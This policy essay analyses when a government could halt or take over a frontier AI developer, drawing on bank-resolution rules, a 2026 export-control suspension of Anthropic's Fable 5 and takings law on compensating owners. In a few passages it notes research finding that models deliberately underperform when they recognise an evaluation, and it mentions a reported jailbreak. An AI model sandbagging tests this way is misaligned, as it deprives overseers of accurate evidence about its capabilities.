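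A developer's admission that its model is dangerous does not seem enough to justify a takeover. A drug company that sells a medicine only to hospitals concedes that the medicine is dangerous in the wrong hands, but not that the state should run the company. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but the danger also depends on who can use it, how well its safeguards work and how securely the company keeps it. A takeover trigger would need to cover both the model's capabilities and these other factors, much as a capital ratio compares a bank's capital with its risks.

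*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) tries to base such a measure on bank capital rules. The first part estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many users and systems it reaches. A model scoring 0.9 for independence and 0.8 for reach would count at 72 percent of its computing power, but at 4.5 percent if it were in a sealed test environment with a reach score of 0.05. Because a sealed model can be connected to the outside world in an afternoon, Mehta sets a minimum reach score for very capable models.

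The second part measures how thoroughly experts have tested the model. Mehta counts an hour of testing in full if the tester can inspect the model's internals, but as 0.2 hours if the tester can only type questions into it, so 1,000 hours of such questioning would count as 200. Mehta applies a further discount for testers who aren't independent of the company. The weights are placeholders. A third score covers how consistently the model behaves under attack. The worse the results, the stricter the controls a company must accept, such as isolated networks, slower releases and outside audits.

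Mehta designed this scheme to tighten safeguards, not to seize companies. Mehta is wary of sharp cut-offs because companies learn to stay just below them, so controls would mostly follow recent averages, with a few fixed thresholds for sudden jumps. A takeover either happens or doesn't, so it can't follow an average. But the steps before it can be gradual, as they are for banks, which would give a company several chances to avoid a takeover.

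Unlike a loan book under audit, a model can behave differently because it is being tested. Mehta cites research in which models did worse on purpose when they recognised an evaluation.

Using the companies' own ratings as triggers would also encourage them to understate the danger. At present, a developer that rates its model as dangerous gets some bad publicity and perhaps some good. If the owners could also lose their company, its managers would have a strong incentive to rate the model just below the threshold. Banks have the same incentive to recognise losses late, even though they are subject to accounting standards and outside examiners. An official body would therefore have to set the AI threshold and do the testing.

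A serious incident is easier to prove because it has already happened, but by then the harm may be done. It can also be hard to say whose fault it was, for example when a stranger tricks a model into helping with a crime. Reporting rules could also miss some incidents. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". A narrow reading would leave out an accident with a model that only the company's staff use. Small incidents are probably most useful as grounds for an inspection or a limited order, with a takeover kept for cases where the company can't or won't fix the problem.

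A company's refusal to obey a safety order is the clearest trigger for a takeover. The state and the company argue about the danger when the order is issued, and at that stage the state is demanding much less than control of the company. After that, the only dispute is whether the company obeyed. Bank law similarly allows a takeover for wilful violation of a final order, but orders to a company with dangerous models would have to take effect within hours, before every appeal is finished. A company that obeys keeps its independence, which is acceptable as long as obeying removes the danger.

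### Triggers that have little to do with danger

The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards tighter control of AI companies: a model crossing a widely recognised threshold, officials learning too late about a major training run, military dependence on the models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The first two are about danger, but the last two are about what the state wants from the company and would justify seizing a developer even if its models were perfectly safe.

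An official in a dispute with an AI developer should not also be able to declare it dangerous and take it over. Early in 2026, for example, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March the Defense Secretary moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. A finding that a developer is dangerous would be more credible from a body that doesn't buy AI models.

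Congress has not supplied a usable trigger. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Cairo Review, which quotes the bill, interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning. The phrase names a possible outcome but not the finding that would lead to it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would still need someone to enforce it and a definition that an inspector could apply to a particular model.

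### The cost of being wrong

Any trigger will sometimes apply to a safe company and sometimes miss a dangerous one. How certain the state must be before acting depends on which mistake is worse.

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of a takeover that turns out to be wrong, and *H* the harm that a justified takeover avoids. Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Acting is better when the first is larger than the second, which happens when

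*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

A takeover disrupts a firm even when it is justified, so *H* has to be the harm prevented minus the cost of the takeover. Suppose a takeover of Bank B costs 3 and prevents losses of 30, of which creditors would bear 20 in a break-up and borrowers and other banks would bear 10. Then *H* is 27, and the regulator should act if the chance of failure is above 10 percent.

Suppose that a takeover of Developer D would destroy 240 of value, or 30 percent of what its shares are worth, because customers would leave and work would slow down. Suppose also that a dangerous model would do 3,000 of damage if the company carried on as before. The case for a takeover then depends on how much of that damage it would prevent.

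| | Cost of takeover (*C*) | Harm prevented | *H* | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank B | 3 | 30 | 27 | 10% |
| D, takeover prevents 80% of the damage | 240 | 2,400 | 2,160 | 10% |
| D, takeover prevents 16% of the damage | 240 | 480 | 240 | 50% |

If the takeover works well, the state needs no more certainty about D than about Bank B, even though the mistake would cost eighty times as much. If it works badly, the danger has to be more likely than not to justify a takeover. Two officials who both put the danger at 25 percent would reach opposite decisions if one believed the second row of the table and the other the third.

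Nobody can measure most of these inputs for D. The FDIC can use thousands of past bank failures to estimate how often a bank with given ratios fails and what a rescue saves. There is no such record for catastrophes caused by AI models, so *p* is a judgement, and the 3,000 is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The share of damage that a takeover would prevent is just as uncertain, because no state has run a frontier developer and another company may soon release a similar model.

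D's share price would react within minutes, which makes the cost *C* look easier to estimate, but the price measures only the owners' loss. If customers move to a rival that serves them nearly as well, the rival gains part of what D's shareholders lose, so the economy loses much less than they do. The price can also understate *C*, because it leaves out the cost to customers who can't easily switch and the cost of other companies becoming afraid to invest.

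Despite these gaps, the formula helps explain why delay makes it harder to justify taking over a thriving developer. If *C* stays at 30 percent of the shares' value and the harm prevented stays at 2,400, the state needed a probability above 5 percent when the shares were worth 400, needs one above 10 percent now that they are worth 800, and will need one above 20 percent at 1,600. The required probability doubles whenever the company's value doubles, so waiting for stronger evidence helps the case for a takeover only if the estimated probability rises faster than the share price. The harm may also grow, in which case the required probability rises more slowly or not at all, but officials can observe only the share price.

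This is an argument for fixing the threshold in law early, before anyone knows which company will cross it or what that company will be worth, and for seeking a cheaper alternative to a takeover.

### When an order to stop is enough

Bank law reserves resolution for cases in which nothing milder will work. For an AI developer, the obvious milder measure is a stop order, which binds the company to halt a model's training, internal use or release but leaves it with its owners. A stop order can't save a failing bank, because a bank forbidden to make new loans still owes its depositors their money, and the announcement may well make them run. At an AI developer, most of the danger comes from people using the model or from the company building the next one, and a stop order can halt both.

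The clearest test of this so far came in June 2026, when Anthropic had just launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards for public use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, suspending access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The Commerce Department had used its export control powers. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody without trying to sort customers by nationality, and kept its other models running. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

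Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The report came from Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models, according to *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (NDTV Profit, 2026). Anthropic said the government had described one narrow method, asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up only a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. According to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026), the company warned that the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

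The government never published its evidence, and Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, so it is hard to say who was right. But if other models did offer the same help, halting Fable 5 prevented almost no harm, and even certainty about the flaw would not have justified the order. An order against one company makes sense only if that company's model adds to the danger.

The episode was still a fairly impressive demonstration that the state can stop a thriving developer. Anthropic, worth $965 billion at its latest funding round, disagreed but obeyed the same day, without officials having to replace any managers. They eased some of the limits on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, after the company had promised to address security risks and work with the government on standards for future models. Anthropic's share offering followed less than five months later, so the halt can't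 have done much lasting damage to its value.

The procedure was much less impressive. The order came in a private letter without details, and Ghaffary and Eastland report doubts about whether export controls can be used to regulate access to a model at all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said that his office had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no law required his approval. OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, but said that such oversight should not become the long-term default. By October the administration had a framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as a de facto licensing system. Because the framework was unpublished, it was unclear which models it covered, whereas a bank's directors can look up the capital ratio at which they lose control.

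### Who should be able to block a model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more regular version of this power on 30 November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and control over the general pace of progress. Amodei rejects a full stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first.

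Two of the principles would let the state issue stop orders. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that testing showed to pose an unacceptable risk. They could also block a model that crossed a capability threshold, unless its safety and security had improved to match. Amodei suggests no values for the thresholds, which a qualified agency would set. He names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, as a candidate.

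The proposal leaves the hardest part, choosing the numbers, to somebody else. That is defensible because a developer shouldn't write its own limits, but it also lets Amodei support the principle without committing Anthropic to any particular threshold. Anthropic would have less to fear from a rule that also binds its rivals. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A three-month order against D alone could therefore end its lead, while the same order against every company with a similar model would do it little harm.

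OpenAI's June document, by contrast, would leave the release decision to the company. The most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. A new agency short of staff and computers will miss deadlines, and whenever CAISI missed one, the company could release the model without penalty. Prompt corrective action has the reverse default, so when the 90 days run out, the bank loses its independence unless officials have justified an exception.

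Amodei's speed limit is closer to the bank rule. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to develop its next frontier models, except for safety work. The agency could extend the wait, but the initial period would apply even if officials did nothing.

Anthropic has already tried some of this voluntarily. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which gives no support to the fear that a short halt ruins a developer. But the rise may have had other causes, and investors may react differently to a delay that a regulator imposes.

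Officials can use the formula to compare a stop order with a takeover. Suppose an order against D's new model costs 60 and prevents half of the 3,000 of damage. It is then worth issuing if the probability of real danger is above 60/1,500, or 4 percent. The takeover costs 180 more and prevents another 900, so it beats the order only above 180/900, or 20 percent. Between 4 and 20 percent, the order is the better choice. Under a last-resort test, officials must compare the takeover with the order as well as with doing nothing, which in this example raises the probability they need before seizing the company from 10 to 20 percent.

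### When a stop order fails

The comparison assumes that the order works. If D finds ways around it and the order prevents only 300 of damage, the order is worth its cost only above 20 percent. The takeover is then justified first, at 10 percent. A statute could allow a takeover when no lesser order would reduce the danger enough in the time available.

Open defiance is the simplest case. D's managers control the computers that run the model, and they might decide that a fine is cheaper than a halt. Anthropic's obedience in June is weak evidence of how a company would behave if the order covered its main product for a year. Officials would have other means of pressure before a takeover, since D may rent its computers from cloud companies that could cut it off. The Cairo Review suggests that these companies may become a kind of regulator, given Amazon's part in the Fable 5 case. But a cut-off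 could also disable D's harmless services and hurt customers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

If a thief copies the model, neither an order to D nor a takeover of D will help against the copy. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run it. The state therefore has its best chance to act before the theft, when it finds that D can't protect the file. Even then, it should first order D to improve security or take the model offline, because such weaknesses are probably common. Diario TI reports that Anthropic, which advertises its caution, found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, though many may have been trivial. A takeover is easier to justify if D has ignored several such orders, or if the suspected thieves include its own managers.

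Hidden internal use is the hardest case, because officials may not know that the order is failing. D could withdraw its new model from customers, as instructed, and keep using it privately to design the next one. The Fable 5 order would have done little to prevent this, because it reportedly restricted foreign nationals, so American employees could lawfully have kept using the model. Mehta points out that companies' internal systems often include the most capable versions and are among the least regulated. OpenAI says that policymakers have limited visibility into how far AI is already speeding up its own development.

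Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in every frontier company, with access like an employee's, an arrangement similar to bank supervision. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised this access, but the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither has yet given it in full, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. That is a weak reason to keep evaluators out, because bank examiners see commercial secrets every day and face criminal penalties for leaking them. Thezvi also suspects that companies could easily game mandatory risk reports.

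When officials suspect hidden use, it would be better to order D to open its computer logs to inspectors within a day or two than to seize a company worth 800 billion dollars on suspicion alone. If the inspectors find nothing, D has lost very little. If D refuses, its refusal is the trigger for seizing it, and officials don't have to prove what the model can do.

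## What the owners must be paid

If Developer D refuses to let inspectors in and the state seizes the company, its shareholders will ask for the $800 billion their shares were worth. Bank resolution authorities seldom face such a claim, because a bank's shares are usually worth little by the time the authorities act. But they have a standard way to calculate what shareholders and creditors are due, based on the "no creditor worse off" rule, and someone drafting an AI law might well copy it. For D, this method would produce a payment of $50 billion.

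### How the calculation works for a bank

An independent valuer makes the calculation after the takeover. In Britain, according to Better Regulation's *Regulation 6 Mandatory provisions*, the valuer assumes that the bank entered insolvency immediately before the authorities stepped in, and estimates what each affected person would have received. The valuer then estimates what that person actually received, or is likely to receive. Anyone who did worse under the takeover is due the difference. According to the same source, the valuer must disregard any rescue money from the Bank of England or the Treasury. Otherwise, shareholders could claim part of the money that the state had spent to protect everyone else.

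In the imagined insolvency, a liquidator sells the assets, pays the costs of the sale and distributes the rest to creditors in their legal order. Shareholders get something only if every creditor has received full payment.

The resolution of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, shows why the owners of a bank in resolution usually get nothing. The European authorities put it into resolution on 7 June 2017, and its larger rival Santander bought it for one euro. The Single Resolution Board's *Explanatory Note on the 'Valuation 3' Report* (2018) gives the accounting firm Deloitte's later estimates of what an ordinary liquidation would have produced, depending on how long the liquidator had to sell the assets.

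| Time allowed for the liquidation | Loss for unsecured creditors (billion euros) | Left for shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 8 to 14 | 0 |
| 3 years | 5.8 to 11.5 | 0 |
| 7 years | 3.3 to 8.5 | 0 |

The losses came partly from the discounts that buyers would have demanded on the loans, and partly from the cost of dismissing staff, ending contracts and fighting lawsuits. More time would have helped the creditors, but even in the best case they would have been 3.3 billion euros short. Shareholders would still have received nothing if Deloitte's estimate had been wrong by 3 billion. In November 2023 the EU's General Court upheld the Single Resolution Board's decision to pay no compensation, and according to Euronews (2023), the judges found Deloitte's method correct.

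Bank B is a smaller example with the same result. A liquidator would raise 170 against debts of 190, so the creditors would get about 89 cents in the dollar and the owners nothing. If the authority sells the whole bank for 188 instead, the creditors share 18 more than in a liquidation. The owners get nothing either way, so they have no claim.

The rule matters more when an authority treats similar creditors differently. Suppose B's creditors all rank equally, and the authority moves 150 of its debts to a buyer who honours them in full. The other 40 stay behind with assets that fetch 30. In a liquidation, their holders would have received about 36, so they are due about 6 more. *Bad Banks and the "No Creditor Worse Off" Compensation Scheme* (2016) describes a real dispute of this sort. BlackRock and other institutional investors challenged the Bank of Portugal for moving their bonds into a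 "bad bank", while small investors reportedly got better treatment.

### Three possible answers for Developer D

In a liquidation, D's parts would fetch 90, which would leave the owners 50 after the debts. But comparing with liquidation makes little sense here, because D would go on selling its models if the state did nothing, whereas Bank B would have gone into insolvency if the authority had done nothing.

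The owners will therefore say that the right comparison is with D as a going concern, which makes their loss 800. The government can reply that it could lawfully have barred D from its most dangerous work, which would have left the owners with something worth less than 800. Suppose this lower figure, the restricted value, is 300.

| What the law assumes would have happened without the takeover | Due to Bank B's owners | Due to D's owners |
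|---|---|---|
| The firm goes into liquidation | 0 | 50 |
| The firm carries on as before | 1 | 800 |
| The firm carries on without its most dangerous work | (does not apply) | 300 |

Choosing the wrong comparison costs somebody at most 1 for Bank B but up to 750 for D. Accounting can't settle the choice for D, because each of the three figures can be the correct answer to a different question. A legislature that copied the bank rule word for word would have chosen the figure of 50, perhaps without noticing that it had made a choice.

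The restricted value is the hardest to estimate. Suppose D is expected to earn a steady 42 a year and investors pay 20 times annual earnings for a business like this, so the whole company is worth 840. If the barred model brings in 25 of the 42, the remaining 17 is worth 340, or 300 after debts of 40. But if some of the model's customers would switch to D's safer products, bringing back 5 a year, the owners' stake rises to 400.

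The length of the ban matters even more. The figure of 300 holds only if D can never sell the model. Under the law Amodei proposes, a block would last only until the model's safety and security had caught up. If that took two years, the owners would lose roughly 50 in earnings and their stake would still be worth about 750, as long as D's rivals had not taken its customers in the meantime. A government that wants to pay only 300 therefore has to show that the model could never have become safe enough to sell, which is much harder than showing it is dangerous today.

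D's share price also already reflects some risk of a ban. If investors see a 20 percent chance that regulators will cut the value of their stake to 300, a price of 800 implies that they would pay 925 without that risk. Paying the owners 300 treats as certain an outcome that investors thought fairly unlikely.

The valuation date can also change how much the owners are owed. If officials leak their plans and D's shares fall from 800 to 600 before the takeover, a law that uses the price immediately before the transfer lets the state save 200 through its own leak. Something like this happened at Banca Privada d'Andorra, which AREB valued only after the American accusation had driven away its partners. A fairer law would use an average price from before the first official finding against the company, though that would overpay the owners if the finding revealed a danger they had hidden from investors.

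### Full value and the laundry in Omaha

Under American law, the starting point for compensation is close to the figure of 800. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, which lawyers call a taking. To set the amount, courts try to estimate what a buyer would have paid in a voluntary sale.

The closest precedent for taking over a working business is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). In November 1942 the Army took over a family laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, to wash soldiers' clothes. It kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the three brothers who owned most of the company stayed on to run the plant. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its own customers until the Army left in March 1946. The trial judge told the jurors to ignore the loss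 of customers, and they awarded the company rent of $70,000 a year, plus about $46,000 for damage to the machinery.

The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the government also had to pay for the temporary use of the customer relationships if the company could show they had value. Justice Frankfurter's opinion explains that a government that takes only a shop's building normally owes nothing for the business, because the owner can reopen elsewhere. The owner cannot do that when the government takes over the business itself in order to run it. Earlier courts had reached the same result when cities acquired private water companies.

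The dissenting judges objected that the Army had never used the laundry's customer lists and had no use for them. Frankfurter answered by quoting an earlier judge, Oliver Wendell Holmes: "the question is what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained." For D, this means that a government could not avoid paying for the dangerous model by promising never to use it, and that the owners could not charge extra because the model is very valuable to the military.

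D's owners would find it much easier to prove their company's value in court than the brothers did. The laundry needed solid evidence that a buyer would have paid anything for its customers, whereas investors buy and sell D's shares every day. Still, the opinion contains several arguments for paying D's owners less than 800.

One is that only value that could pass to a new owner counts. The Court said good management adds to this value only as far as its effects would last under somebody else. If D's business would be worth much less without a handful of researchers who would leave under a new owner, a buyer of the whole company would offer less than 840. Shareholders could reply that the market price of 800 already reflects this risk. The founders would be paid nothing for their attachment to the company.

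The Court also treated a temporary taking as a lease, so the government owed rent rather than the price of the business. This could make a temporary takeover of D far cheaper for the state and far worse for the owners. If a fair rent is 8 percent of the shares' value, the state would owe 64 a year, or 96 for eighteen months. If D's rivals overtook it during that time and the shares were worth 500 when returned, the owners would have lost 300 and received 96.

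The laundry's owners had asked for the difference between its value before and after the Army's occupation. The Court refused, partly because an owner whose property had kept its value would then get nothing for years of use. But the government did have to pay for wearing out the laundry's machines faster than normal, as any tenant would. D's owners could reasonably argue that a model that falls eighteen months behind its competitors has worn out too. No court has decided whether that comparison holds.

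Almost as an aside, the Court listed losses caused by the state's police power, its general power to protect public health and safety, among the burdens that owners must bear as citizens. This is the most important passage for a government, because if the state may ban D's most dangerous work under that power, it may not have to pay for the value of that work.

### Reduced value and Northern Rock

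The British Parliament went further in 2008 and decided in advance what a valuer should assume about Northern Rock, then the country's fifth-largest mortgage lender. The bank's assets exceeded its debts on paper, but it relied on borrowing in financial markets, which froze in August 2007. After the BBC reported in September that the bank needed help, depositors withdrew £4.45 billion, about a fifth of retail deposits, within a few days. By the end of 2007 the Bank of England had lent Northern Rock about £27 billion, and the Treasury had guaranteed another £29 billion.

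The British government nationalised Northern Rock on 22 February 2008. The shares had just been trading at 90 pence, which valued the bank at about £379 million. But Parliament required the valuer to assume that all public support had ended and would not return, and a further order required the valuer to assume that the bank could not continue as a going concern and was already in administration, a British insolvency procedure. On these assumptions the valuer found that the shares, some of them held by about 150,000 small shareholders, were worth nothing.

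Much depended on what it meant for the support to have been "withdrawn". The valuer assumed that the bank had sold assets just before nationalisation to repay the Bank of England. Harbinger, a fund with a large holding of preference shares, argued that the loans should be treated as repaid in assets at book value, or as demanded but not yet repaid.

Suppose a bank has assets of 110 on its books and debts of 100, including a loan of 25 from the central bank. If it repays the loan by handing over assets with a book value of 25, it has 85 left against debts of 75, so the shareholders own 10. If it instead has to raise the 25 by selling assets at 70 percent of book value, it must sell assets with a book value of almost 36. It then has slightly over 74 left against debts of 75, and the shareholders own nothing. In *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011), the Upper Tribunal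 upheld the valuer's reading and his valuation of nil.

The shareholders lost at every stage. Maitland Chambers' *SRM Global Master Fund LP v Treasury Commisioners* (2009) summarises the Court of Appeal's judgment. The judges treated the assumptions as Parliament's policy choice to put shareholders where they would have been without public help, not as factual claims for a court to check. In *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the shareholders' complaint as unfounded. The Bank of England had no duty to lend, and the judges thought it legitimate to refuse shareholders value that only its loans had preserved, since paying them would have encouraged other banks to count on similar support.

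This ruling offers only a partial analogy for paying D's owners less than 800. Northern Rock's remaining value depended on support the state was free to withdraw, and the value of D's dangerous model depends on the state not banning it. But the British state had kept Northern Rock alive for months, whereas D owes its value mainly to its customers and needs no permission to do business unless a law says otherwise. If Parliament or Congress had already passed a law making D's model illegal to sell, a valuer could fairly assume a ban. Without such a law, assuming a ban would just be a way to lower the price.

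The European judges also set a limit that makes the figure of 50 hard to defend. They accepted that a state pursuing economic reform or social justice may sometimes pay less than full market value. But they said that taking property without a payment reasonably related to its value is normally disproportionate, and that paying nothing is justifiable only in exceptional circumstances, such as the reunification of Germany. A European government would therefore have some room to argue for 300 if it had a serious estimate to support the number, while an American government would have to justify the same discount under the law of takings.

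The concern about encouraging other firms applies to D in a different form. Suppose building the dangerous model raises the value of the owners' stake from 300 to 800. If the state always pays full value, they gain 500 whether or not it takes over the company. If it pays the restricted value of 300, they gain only if there is no takeover. But with a 40 percent chance of a takeover, their stake's expected value would still be 600, twice what it would be without the model. A lower payment reduces the incentive to build dangerous models but doesn't remove it.

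### When the state may owe little or nothing

The simplest argument for paying nothing is that nobody owns a right to harm the public. In the nineteenth century Kansas banned the making and selling of beer, and a brewer named Mugler demanded compensation. The Supreme Court refused, holding that a valid law takes nothing from owners when it stops them from using their property in ways that endanger the community's health, morals or safety. By the same reasoning, if D's model helps strangers to attack hospitals, a ban on selling it would take nothing from D, because D never had a right to sell it.

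But the doctrine covers only harmful uses of property. Kansas stopped Mugler from brewing beer, but it did not take over his brewery for another use. If 500 of D's value comes from dangerous work and 300 from ordinary products, the argument may excuse the state from paying the 500, but it doesn't justify taking the 300 for free. On this argument, D's owners would get nothing only if all of the company's value came from harmful work.

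Two cases from the Second World War show the same distinction. The government ordered gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for producing other metals, and the Supreme Court found no taking. When the government seized coal mines to keep them running during a strike, it had to pay. A stop order to D resembles the closure of the gold mines, and a takeover resembles the seizure of the coal mines, which is a reason to expect a much larger bill for the takeover. However, courts give the government unusual freedom to regulate in wartime.

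The government might sometimes have to compensate the owners for a stop order. When a regulation reduces a property's value without taking it over, American courts usually weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A ban that cut D's shares from 800 to 300 would do great damage but leave the owners with a valuable company, so much would depend on what they could reasonably have expected. The Supreme Court has given weaker protection to companies in industries with a long history of public concern and regulation, such as pesticides. Frontier AI has only a short history of this kind, but each new law adds to it, and people who bought D's shares after Congress passed a takeover law could hardly claim surprise.

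The other argument for paying nothing is public necessity. When American forces retreated from the Philippines in the same war, they destroyed privately owned oil stocks to keep them from the Japanese army. The Supreme Court held that the owners were due nothing, because the danger was imminent. The ruling would help a government that had to wipe D's computers while thieves were copying the model, but much less if officials had watched D for a year, issued two orders and then run the company for another year, since they would have had time to arrange payment.

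A government could also use these doctrines in sequence to get a company cheaply. It could issue a stop order, which costs it nothing, wait for the shares to fall to 300, take D over at that price, and then lift the order and sell the company for 800. Northern Rock's shareholders similarly accused the British government of expecting a large profit from selling the bank, though the judges found no evidence that profit was the motive. The law could give D's former owners 300 at first and a right to the difference if the state later allowed the model and sold the company for more.

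### The arguments about AI companies in 2026

The main American dispute so far is about sharing AI wealth. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the federal government take half the stock of major AI companies, which he calls a one-time 50 percent tax. He argues that the public has a claim to what the companies built because they trained their models on humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment.

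Ilya Somin, a legal scholar, replied in June 2026 with *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He argues that seizing shares without payment is plainly a taking, whatever the government calls it. Seizing only half the shares is still a taking, he says, just as seizing half of somebody's house would be. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court found a taking because a New York law made a landlord give up a small part of a roof to a cable box.

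Somin's constitutional argument seems strong. A tax normally takes money according to a general rule, but this plan would transfer control of a few named companies, and Sanders presents control as one of its purposes. Somin's answer to the claim about public contributions is also fairly convincing. Almost everything people produce draws on earlier knowledge, so the claim would justify taking nearly any property. If a company used copyrighted works illegally, the remedy is for the copyright owners to sue, which could get them money that a government shareholding would not.

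A narrower version of the argument from public contributions survives these objections. Valuers can already subtract specific contributions and debts. If authors have claims against D that a court would probably value at 60, a buyer would pay 740 for the shares, and so should the state. If 50 of D's value came from a government contract that officials could lawfully cancel the next day, they could cite Northern Rock to justify excluding that 50. These deductions are limited and supported by evidence, unlike a general discount for the internet's contribution, which nobody has suggested a way to calculate.

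Somin also opposes government ownership as a policy, and prefers restrictions on dangerous uses of AI. He thinks a government monopoly would increase the danger by concentrating power in politicians' hands. That is a good argument against taking over a company that will obey restrictions. It is a weaker argument against taking over D, which has refused an inspection, because restrictions work only if somebody can check that the company obeys them. His constitutional objection doesn't apply to a takeover with full payment, because the clause he relies on requires payment for a taking for public use but doesn't forbid the taking.

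A harder question is whether D's model weights, its most valuable asset, count as property. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that copyright probably can't protect the weights, because a mathematical process produces them, not a human author. Patents rarely fit either. Companies therefore protect their weights mainly as trade secrets, which the Supreme Court treated as property in a 1984 case brought by the pesticide maker Monsanto.

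A secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public. An official who ran D and shared its weights with outside laboratories, or published how D trained them, might destroy property worth hundreds of billions even if the state later returned the company. Musser cautions that there is little precedent, since few companies have made such claims. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California disclosure law for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had not shown that the law threatened any actual secret. That case is on appeal.

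Musser's article is most useful to drafters on procedure. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients, and Musser attributes this to the law's lack of any way for the companies to claim compensation. In the Monsanto case, by contrast, the Supreme Court accepted a system that required companies to go through arbitration before going to court. A takeover law with its own valuer and appeals would therefore be more likely to survive than one that didn't specify how owners could claim compensation. It would also fit the Financial Stability Board's advice that courts should award money rather than reverse a takeover, though it is unclear whether judges would accept that limit.

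### Who would pay the bill

Banks can usually pay for a resolution because the amounts are limited to the losses. If Bank B's creditors got only 170 and the authority wanted to repay them in full, it would need another 20. In the euro area, any compensation under the "no creditor worse off" rule comes from the Single Resolution Fund, as the Single Resolution Board (2020) notes in its final decision on Banco Popular. The banking industry finances the fund. The Financial Stability Board wants authorities to recover their losses from shareholders and unsecured creditors first, and from the rest of the financial system if necessary. The FDIC's special charge on banks after SVB and Signature failed averaged about $150 million a bank.

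A takeover of D involves no loss of this kind. The state would be buying a company, and the state's final cost would depend on what the company is worth afterwards. Suppose the state keeps the dangerous model off the market and later sells D, without the model, for 300.

| Paid to the owners | Received when the state sells D | Net result for the state |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 300 | Loses 500 |
| 300 | 300 | Breaks even |
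| 50 | 300 | Gains 250 |

The last row shows another reason to reject liquidation value. If a state profits from declaring companies dangerous, it will have trouble persuading people that safety was its only motive.

If the state does pay 800, a levy on the industry would be very hard to design. Four rivals sharing a net cost of 500 would owe 125 each, which might cripple some of them and would give all of them a reason to lobby against any takeover. Charging them something could be justified, since many of D's customers would move to them. But D's rivals are the companies most likely to be taken over next, so the levy would fall on the few firms whose safety the state is worried about. Recovering the money from D's shareholders would defeat the purpose of paying them, and D's creditors have lost nothing.

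That leaves taxpayers, who have at least benefited if the danger was real. In the earlier example, a takeover that worked well prevented 2,400 of damage. The payment to the owners does not belong in the cost *C* that officials weigh against this harm, because it only moves money from taxpayers to shareholders, apart from the side effects of higher taxes or borrowing. But a minister who has to ask for 800 billion dollars may find reasons to think the danger is uncertain, so full compensation could cause a new kind of forbearance.

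The state could reduce the bill or spread it out in several ways. It could take control for a limited time and pay rent. It could let the owners keep their shares, though that raises problems of control. Or it could order the owners to sell, as Congress did in 2024 when it required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or face a ban in the United States. A private buyer would then pay instead of the state. But few buyers could afford D, most of those that could are its competitors or large cloud companies, and a new owner would have as much reason as the old one to keep selling the dangerous model.

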